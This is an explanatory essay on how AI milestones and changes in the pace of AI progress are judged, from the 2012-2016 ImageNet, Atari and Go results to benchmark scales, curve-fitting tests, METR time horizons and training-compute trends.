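# Turning points in AI progress and how milestones are judged

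## Background: machine learning from 2012 to 2016 and the terms needed to judge it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a skill from examples or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Between 2012 and 2016 it produced several well-publicised results. Programs named the objects in photographs, wrote captions for them, learned video games from the pixels on the screen and beat professional players at the board game Go. Anyone who followed the news had to judge three things, which come up again with every new announcement.

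One question is whether progress has changed pace. Mallah reported in *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015* (29 December 2015) that people in the field acknowledged progress was accelerating year by year.

Another question is whether a system has achieved the result its makers announce. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) wrote that a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, played more than half of 49 Atari games at over 75% of a professional's level. A sceptical blogger asked in FastML's *What you wanted to know about AI* why the threshold was 75% and not 100%.

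Mallah's article ended with a list of predictions for 2016, including "an AI finally dominating the game of Go".

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program built from many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, and uses the sum of the products to compute its output. In many networks of this period, the output was the sum if it was positive and zero otherwise. With inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, this output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where b is another adjustable number. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the pixels' colour values and the last layer outputs a score for each category.

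Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers. The layers between the input and output do work that people used to do by hand, such as deciding which edges and textures help to tell a mosque from a boathouse. Markoff (2012) traces the idea to the 1950s in the New York Times article *Scientists See Advances in Deep Learning, a Part of Artificial Intelligence*.

Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first answers are worthless. The training program feeds in a labelled example, measures the error in the output, uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with more examples. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2015) put 1.2 million labelled photographs through their networks about 80 times. This took three to four weeks on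 four or eight graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel.

How error is measured depends on the task. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues at Google, 2014) describes an image-captioning network that produces a sentence word by word, assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each step. The error for a human-written caption is the sum of −log p over its words, where p is the probability the network assigned to each one. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the error and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so training pushes the network towards the words people chose.

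Video games provide a score but no correct moves to copy, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. Their network took in the last four screen images and estimated the reward still to come after each possible joystick action, with later rewards counting for less. The program stored its moves and trained on random samples of them. For each sampled move, it compared the network's estimate with r + γ max Q, where r is the reward that followed, max Q is the highest estimate for the next screen, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. It then adjusted the network's weights to reduce the difference. The textbook *Learning to Play* (October 2026) still treats learning actions directly from pixels as a major achievement.

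Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* describes two ways to estimate it. If a paper gives enough detail, analysts count the operations for one training example and multiply by the number of passes. Otherwise, they estimate it from the training time and the number of GPUs, usually assuming that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed.

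In the Microsoft paper, Kaiming He and colleagues put one of their 19-layer models at 1.9 × 10¹⁰ operations per image. A training pass takes around three times as many, because calculating the weight changes requires working back through all the layers. Training on 1.2 million images for 80 rounds therefore takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. If each operation is one multiplication and one addition, as is usual in such tables, the total is about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

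### The ImageNet benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems over time. The standard benchmark for image recognition was the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain how it worked in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The organisers released over a million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. They also released test photographs but withheld their labels. Entrants submitted up to five guesses per test photograph, and a server calculated the top-5 error, which is the percentage of photographs whose official label was not among the five guesses.

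The contest's categories were fixed only from 2012 on, since the organisers changed some of them in 2011 and again in 2012. Over the first five contests, the winner's error fell from 28.2% to 6.7%. A fixed test also keeps its labelling errors. Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on about 5 of the 1,500 test images they checked. Twelve years later, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presented a complete relabelling of ImageNet's public validation images, because accuracy on them is still the figure vision researchers report most widely.

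### Timeline

- 2012: A team from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet challenge with a deep network at 16.4% error, against 26.2% for the next team, and Russakovsky and colleagues call this win "the major breakthrough".
- December 2013: Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented a network design that learned seven Atari games and beat an expert human player at three of them.
- November 2014: Microsoft, Google, Stanford, Toronto and other groups released captioning systems based on deep learning almost at once, a burst that Platt, in *Rapid Progress in Automatic Image Captioning*, compared to the Cambrian explosion.
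- February 2015: He and colleagues reported an ImageNet error of 4.94%, and Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reported 4.8%, both below the 5.1% measured for a person.
- February 2015: *Nature* published DeepMind's extended Atari work, in which the same design learned 49 games.
- October 2015: DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 behind closed doors, which became public on 27 January 2016, as PBS reported in *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world's most complicated board game* (2016).
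- March 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, whom Google DeepMind describes as the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul.

These events are not independent. Mnih and colleagues cropped their Atari screens to a square because the image-processing code they had borrowed from the Toronto team required square inputs. Vinyals and colleagues took a network trained to classify images, removed its final classification layer and fed the output of the remaining layers into a sentence generator. Silver, Huang and colleagues built AlphaGo around two kinds of deep network, one to select moves and one to evaluate positions (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). Counting the list as seven separate pieces of evidence about progress therefore partly counts the same advance several times.

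### Milestones, human baselines and resolution

In forecasting, a milestone is a stated result, such as beating the best human Go players, whose date of achievement people try to predict or establish. "A top-5 error below 5.1% on the 2012 ImageNet test set" qualifies, but "understanding images" does not, because nobody could name the day it happened. People also use the word more loosely. Abate (2014), writing for Stanford's news service, quoted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calling her group's captioning system "an important milestone", and Google used the word for the victory over Lee Sedol.

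The 5.1% in that example is a human baseline, the measured human performance with which a system is compared. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two annotators, who labelled test images under the contest's rule of five guesses. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. In nearly half of those errors, the annotator had not thought of the right category, out of a thousand possible ones.

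He and colleagues compared their network with the better annotator, whose error was 5.1% on a sample of 1,500 images. That figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, much larger than the network's lead of 0.16 points. The two also failed on different images. More than a third of the annotator's errors came from fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, where networks did well, while He and colleagues' network missed images of spotlights that people would not find hard. He and colleagues also wrote that the result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general.

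Baselines vary just as much elsewhere. DeepMind's 2013 human baseline for Atari was an expert's median score after about two hours of playing each game. Microsoft's captioning system scored higher than human captions on one automatic metric and lower on another.

Resolution is the decision that a predicted event did or did not happen by its date. This can be difficult when a source is inconsistent. The 2019 AI Index report puts the first method to surpass human performance on ImageNet in 2015, but some pages later lists the human-level result under 2016. A prediction's wording can also be open to interpretation. Mallah's prediction about Go used the word "dominating". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol within the year, but did not beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, until 2017. A question about when a program would first beat a Go professional also has to specify whether the date that counts is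 October 2015, when Fan Hui lost, or January 2016, when the public heard about it.

### Inputs and results

Benchmark scores and match wins are results, and the compute, money, data and researchers' time that laboratories use to get them are inputs. Both can grow quickly, and people who say that AI has sped up do not always make clear which they mean.

The best-known input figures come from an analysis by the AI company OpenAI, summarised in the AI Index report. Before 2012, the compute used for prominent AI results doubled about every two years. After 2012, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold in all. These figures measure how much calculation laboratories were willing to pay for, not how much their programs improved.

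Using more resources sometimes produces a better result. Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes a version of the program that ran across many machines and played more strongly than the single-machine version. But the resources needed for a given result can change. Ioffe and Szegedy changed how a network handles the numbers passing between its layers, and reached the same ImageNet accuracy as before with 14 times fewer training steps. Costs fell by an even larger factor. According to the AI Index report, training a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet cost over $2,323 on rented computers in October 2017 and slightly more than $12 in September 2018. Spending fell while accuracy stayed the same, so neither measure alone would show the gain in efficiency.

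### Jumps and changes of pace

Even with a good measure of results, "faster" can mean two things. A jump is a one-time rise above the trend, after which progress continues at its old rate. A change of pace is a lasting change in the trend's slope. The table gives invented benchmark scores that rise by 2 points a year until year 4.

| Year | Steady progress | Jump | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
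| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| 7 | 22 | 28 | 40 |

The usual unit for a jump is years of progress at the earlier rate. In year 5 the score is 24, but the old trend would have given 18. At 2 points a year, the extra 6 points make a jump of three years. Some writers call this a discontinuity. The natural measure for a change of pace is the ratio of the slopes, so going from 2 points a year to 8 makes progress four times as fast.

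The last two columns show an identical leap in year 5, so an observer with data only up to that year cannot tell whether it will last. One more year is enough to distinguish the two patterns here only because the invented scores contain no noise. Real scores are noisy and arrive at irregular intervals, so it can take several more results to tell the patterns apart.

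## How to test whether progress has changed pace

Because real scores are noisy, looking at a graph is a poor way to decide whether progress has sped up. In a better test, the analyst chooses a measure, the scale on which to plot it, and which systems count, in that order. The analyst then fits several rival curves and checks which best predicts results left out of the fitting. The early choices deserve as much care as the statistics, because each can create or hide a change of pace.

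### The measure and its scale

Suppose the measure is a system's error rate on a fixed benchmark. The figures here are invented.

| Year | Error | Fall in percentage points | Log₂ of error | Fall in log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – | 5.32 | – |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 4.32 | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 3.32 | 1 |
| 4 | 5% | 5 | 2.32 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.32 | 1 |

Suppose an image classifier's error rate halves every year, from 40% in year 1 to 2.5% in year 5. Progress is stalling if measured in percentage points, since the gain in year 5 is an eighth of the gain in year 2, but steady if measured by the logarithm of the error. Both descriptions are correct. Percentage points are more useful to someone who has to correct the mistakes. On a million photographs, the system makes 200,000 fewer mistakes in year 2 than the year before, but only 25,000 fewer in year 5. The logarithm is more useful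 for judging how fast the technology improves, because error cannot fall below zero and so cannot keep dropping by the same number of points each year.

The same issue affects the time horizon, the measure that dominates current arguments about pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025 and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's staff estimate how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to attempt them. They then run a model on the tasks and fit a curve for its probability of success, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs. METR plots h on a logarithmic scale,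 where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line.

Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of time horizons are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for a machine rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passing through this flat stretch would show a burst of growth, much of it caused by the choice of unit.

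Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*. A claim about pace needs an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The mathematical point is correct, since stretching the vertical axis can turn a steadily rising curve into a straight line or an accelerating one. Researchers can still test the narrower claim that the logarithm of the time horizon on METR's tasks is rising faster than before. To conclude from this that AI in general is speeding up, they would also need to argue that equal steps on this scale matter equally.

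### Which systems count

An analyst can plot every model, only those that set a record, or only the main releases of a few companies. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to see whether the choice mattered. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept the numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a value, one by carrying the latest record forward and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next.

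The straight-line version guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. Suppose a company's technology improves by 8 points a year. If it releases one model a year, its latest public model is on average half a year old and 4 points behind what the company can do. With quarterly releases, the average lag is a month and a half, or 1 point. During the switch, the public record gains 3 extra points even though the technology improves no faster.

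Combining figures from different producers can also mislead, because growth in the total can speed up even when no single producer's growth has. benjamintodd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. Suppose one firm starts with revenue of 90 that triples every year, and another starts with 10 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

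### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last substantially updated in 2020, looked for jumps in the history of technology. Its measure is

jump in years = (new value − value on the old trend at that date) ÷ yearly rate of the old trend.

In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The old trend would have reached 610, so the invention is 190 units above it. Dividing 190 by 2 gives a jump of 95 years of progress at the old rate. If the trend is exponential, the calculation uses logarithms. For example, if a quantity doubles every five years and a new device reaches eight times the trend value, the device is three doublings, or 15 years, ahead.

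AI Impacts recorded jumps equal to more than 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and classed those of at least 100 years as large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand out. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. The group had picked technologies where jumps seemed likely, so it treats the frequency it found as a rough upper limit.

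Dividing by the old rate means that an impressive result may count as a small jump in a field that already moves fast. If the measure in the example had been rising by 20 units a year, the trend would have reached 700 and the same invention would have counted as a jump of 5 years. AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was a jump of less than ten years on all of AI Impacts' versions of the error rate. That comparison used only two years of earlier contests, which is too short a trend to establish much.

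The assumed shape of the trend matters even more. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend is assumed to be linear or exponential. But Grace (2020), who worked on the investigation, found that the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date. The *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

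A jump can also be the first sign of a change of pace. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace saw this more as a new technology bringing a new rate of progress than as a single leap.

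Chess has a longer and cleaner record than most AI tasks. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another in thousands of games on standard hardware and publishes their ratings. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts assumed a linear trend in the best program's rating and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov during that period, in 1997, but it was a purpose-built machine, so a list of programs on standard hardware would not include it.

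AI Impacts found a jump of four years on the Swedish list in 2008. The Swedish association had moved some programs to faster computers just as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. Two other rating lists that kept their hardware also rose sharply at about that time, so part of the gain was due to better software. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points. The list's jump exceeded those on the other lists by roughly the same amount, and the new computers probably account for that difference. Separating the effects of hardware and software required comparison with the other lists.

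### Fitting curves and predicting new data

To test for a lasting change, an analyst might fit a straight line to the data, then a line with a bend, and compare how well they fit. The bent line always fits at least a little better because it has more freedom. This comparison can be badly misleading, as it is for eight invented yearly scores of 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 12, 14 and 17, made by adding errors of up to 2 points to a steady rise of 2 points a year. The best single line rises by 1.9 points a year. An analyst who looks at the scores first will want to put a bend at year 5, where the fit is excellent, with a rise of 1.3 points a year before the bend and 2.9 after it. Progress then appears to have more than doubled its pace, although the underlying rate was 2 points a year throughout.

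A standard defence against overfitting is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a curve for each extra quantity fitted to the data. For curves like these, it equals n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n, where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted quantities. A lower score is better. The straight line has two fitted quantities and scores 3.9. The bent line has four, including the date of the bend, and scores −8.3. With only eight points, the BIC therefore selects the bent line even though the underlying trend has no bend.

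Later data show the mistake: by year 12 the true trend reaches 24, while the single line predicts 23.5 and the bent line predicts 28.6. Cross-validation applies this idea by fitting each curve to part of the data and judging it by how well it predicts the rest. If the data come in time order, a fair test always uses earlier results to predict later ones, as a forecaster would have to.

### Epoch AI's study of April 2026

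Epoch AI applied this method to four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built from many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index Epoch AI made from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index made from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch AI combined tests of differing difficulty in the mathematics index by modelling the chance that a model answers a question correctly as 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the answers together gives every model an ability score on one scale. The WeirdML index uses the same formula with corrections for guessing.

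Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | A single change of pace, if the BIC favours it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises slowly |
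| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to an early stretch of data with at least four or five points, predicted all the later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. It scored the predictions by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss, and chose in advance the six months after each cut-off as the main comparison. It also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when it left out single observations, or blocks of a tenth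 of the daily data. Epoch AI calls this last check approximate and not a formal statistical test.

Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, compared with a single straight line fitted to the data since 2023. Across these three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The WeirdML index showed no change in pace, and a single line predicted it best. This is weak evidence of steady progress, because the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

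Dividing the models by type leaves less room for picking a convenient break date, although people already knew in 2026 that reasoning models had done well. The cause is also uncertain. Companies began using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computation per answer over the same few months, so "reasoning" covers several changes at once. On each measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the split into two straight lines. The split implies that the pace rose once and then held, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that it is still rising.

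### Why easily checked tasks may overstate the pace

The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they count as fewer than three independent findings. In both fields a computer can check answers automatically, which makes it easy to generate rewards for reinforcement learning millions of times. Benchmark designers like automatic checks for much the same reason. The tasks that are easiest to train on are therefore also the easiest to measure, and an average over benchmarks will give them more weight than they have in ordinary work.

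METR's update of November 2026 included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a lower level of ability, which doesn't mean that progress is slower. When METR compared time horizons across several fields, the levels differed but the exponential trends were similar.

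Rameznaam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents evidence on growth outside benchmarks. OpenAI's data on work inside the company show that the length of task its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, but unlike a score on a philosophy task, they measure the quantity in dispute.

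### METR's reports of November 2026

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. A constant doubling time is a steady pace on METR's logarithmic scale, so testing for a change in pace requires comparing this figure with earlier ones. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The new figure, about 110 days, continues that decline.

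The estimates in this sequence are hard to compare because the tasks have changed. When METR (2026) replaced its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributed the drop to a slightly different mix of task difficulty. A doubling time of 110 days is faster than one of 210 days but slower than one of 89, so the choice of baseline determines whether progress appears to have sped up or slowed. Deciding which is right requires a comparison on the same tasks, over periods fixed in advance.

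Saturation also makes a change of pace harder to detect. A benchmark saturates when systems succeed at nearly everything in it, so it no longer separates good systems from better ones. On a score out of 100, this usually looks like a slowdown. With time horizons, it makes the uncertainty very large, since few remaining tasks are long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the suite it then used. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an interval from 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the rate METR found in November. The November update added much longer tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours.

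If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, which raises the trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that mainly affects recent models is more serious because it can change the slope. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones, and the correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out another such bias, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

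For its other report, published on 5 November, METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks in general was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

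The choice of models affected the estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier estimate from Anthropic was 1.7. METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, a more capable line of models, and no other change of pace.

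In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) tried other fits to METR's graph. A fit that allowed for a jump at Mythos still had a steeper line afterwards, at 1.63 times the earlier slope. Moving the bend ten weeks later raised this to 1.69. Both fits still show a speed-up, though its size differs from METR's estimate, and both figures lie inside METR's interval. dprkay also acknowledged that the whole pattern might be noise, given the large error bars. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that progress during the baseline period of 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast, and that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

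METR attributed most of the speed-up, a very uncertain 80%, to Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work. The evidence for this is harder to judge than the slope. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster. Outsiders can refit the published scores, as dprkay did, but they have to trust METR for much of the explanation.

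## Did machine learning change pace around 2015?

Most people who wrote about AI in 2015 thought it was speeding up, but they relied on impressions rather than fitted curves. More than ten years of later data now make the claim testable. The answer differs between training compute, model size and benchmark results, but in most of the measures that show a lasting speed-up, it began between 2010 and 2012.

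### What people said at the time

Mallah's review of 2015 gave a concrete sign of acceleration. Mallah wrote that most new work in AI built on results other teams had produced earlier the same year, while researchers in most other fields cite work going back decades. A shorter gap between a result and its follow-up could mean faster discovery. It could also mean that more people were working on the same problems and sharing their papers and code.

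In *Why AI development is going to get even faster. (Yes, really!)*, the journalist Jack Clark thought that AI was accelerating because more people were working on it. Researchers in robotics, genomics and control theory were taking up neural networks, and Clark expected insights to flow in both directions. Google had just shown robot arms that learned to pick up objects of any shape, using methods that a Berkeley laboratory had combined only a year earlier. In a 2015 post, Clark described how outsiders rebuilt a program for copying a painter's style within days of its publication, because the paper and the software they needed were free. These observations about people, code and attention could all be right even if results were improving no faster than before.

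The roboticist Rodney Brooks was sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), his reply when the website Edge asked scientists for the most interesting recent news. He agreed that deep learning had performed stunningly and that speech recognition was noticeably better than two or three years before. But he argued that every breakthrough had been years in the making, and he saw no scientific reason to expect a sudden and sustained series of them. Enthusiasts had made similar predictions in the 1950s, 1960s and 1980s.

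Brooks also thought people were misreading the demonstrations. A person who translates a story well can also say which of its characters are grieving, so people assume a translation program could do the same. If they make this mistake, a run of good demonstrations will look like more progress than it is.

In effect, Brooks accepted that there had been jumps but denied that the pace had changed. The essay's forecast of slow and steady progress now looks wrong, since METR finds time horizons growing about tenfold a year. But that growth is little help in judging whether the pace changed around 2015, which requires evidence from the years on either side.

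### The 2016 survey of researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The survey ran in May and June 2016, and 352 people replied, about a fifth of those contacted. When asked whether machine learning had progressed faster in the first or second half of their careers, 67% said the second half and 10% said the first. A table in the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures: 65% for the second half, 11% for the first and 24% for "about equal".

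The median career was six years, so a typical respondent had started in 2010 and was comparing the three years before mid-2013 with the three years after. Answers to that comparison are nearly useless for dating a change. Suppose progress ran at 1 unit a year and then doubled to 2. If it doubled at the start of 2012, the respondent saw 4.5 units in the first half and 6 in the second. If it doubled in mid-2015, the respondent saw 3 units and then 4. In both cases the second half had a third more progress, so the respondent gives the same answer.

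Even steady progress could produce that answer. If some ability doubles every two years throughout a six-year career, the gain in the second half is 2.8 times the gain in the first. The question did not specify how to measure progress, so a respondent who thinks in absolute gains would call the second half faster, while one who thinks in doublings would say the pace was the same in both halves.

Researchers with long careers were better placed to compare 2015 with earlier decades, but they were less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues checked public profiles and found that respondents had been in the field for 8.6 years on average, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents. The survey is good evidence that most researchers felt an acceleration, but it can't show whether the acceleration came in 2012 or 2015, or whether it was more than ordinary exponential growth.

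### Training compute since 1952

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 systems spanning seven decades. They mostly chose systems that had more than 1,000 citations, were historically important, made a notable advance over earlier results or had an important use. They expected most estimates to be right within a factor of two. To allow for this error, they refitted each trend 1,000 times on resampled data, multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two.

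They divided the history into three groups. The yearly growth in the last column follows from the doubling time.

| Group | Period | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5-fold |
| Ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3-fold |
| Large-scale models | September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3-fold |

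Before 2010, the doubling time of compute was close to that of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Better chips roughly accounted for this growth. After 2010, compute grew 3.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, too fast for better chips alone to explain.

The change of pace around 2010 is the clearest in the data. The intervals for the doubling time before and after it are far apart, and moving the start from 2010 to 2012 changes the later doubling time only from 5.6 months to 5.7. There was no jump at the transition, so the exact date is a matter of judgement. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 to the more usual 2012, the year of Toronto's ImageNet win. By 2010 researchers were already training large networks on GPUs, and deep networks had beaten their rivals at reading handwritten digits and modelling text.

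### The proposed break in late 2015

The third group provides the main statistical evidence for a turning point in 2015. It begins with AlphaGo, and Sevilla and colleagues attribute it to large corporations with bigger budgets. They put its starting level at 100 to 1,000 times the existing trend in their conclusion, but at 10 to 100 times in their abstract.

Ordinary models had been gaining 0.63 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a 100-fold rise equals about three years of progress, and a 1,000-fold rise nearly five. The abstract's lower figure of tenfold equals about a year and a half. All of these are well under the ten years at which AI Impacts starts to record a jump.

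The group then grew 2.3-fold a year, while the models below it grew 4.3-fold. If both rates held, a 100-fold gap would close by early 2023 and a 1,000-fold gap by late 2026. On the paper's figures, companies moved some spending forward by a few years, and the rest of the field would catch up. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the slower growth might be due to a chip shortage, budget limits, unpublished models or noise.

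Sixteen models is a small sample, and the paper gives the number as 19 or 20 elsewhere. Ordinary models show no sign of a break. Their compute doubled every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards, with widely overlapping intervals.

Record-setting models are those that used more compute than any before them. The compute they used jumped around September 2015 but did not grow faster afterward. It doubled every 7.2 months before the jump and every 7.5 months after it. These figures leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two later versions of AlphaGo that used extraordinary amounts of compute. Including both makes growth after 2016 slower, with a doubling time of 8.5 months in the paper's table and about a year in its text.

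Game-playing systems are also a poor starting point for a trend. When Sevilla and colleagues split the data by field, compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision models and every 4.8 months for language models, both with fairly narrow intervals. They found no consistent trend for games, where the interval runs from compute halving every four months to doubling every three years. AlphaGo could be far above the ordinary trend just because compute varies so widely among game-playing systems.

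### How to tell a large-scale model from an ordinary one

Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large-scale models by looking at the graph, then found a rule that gave a similar list. Under that rule, a model from 2016 or later counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for models published within two years of it.

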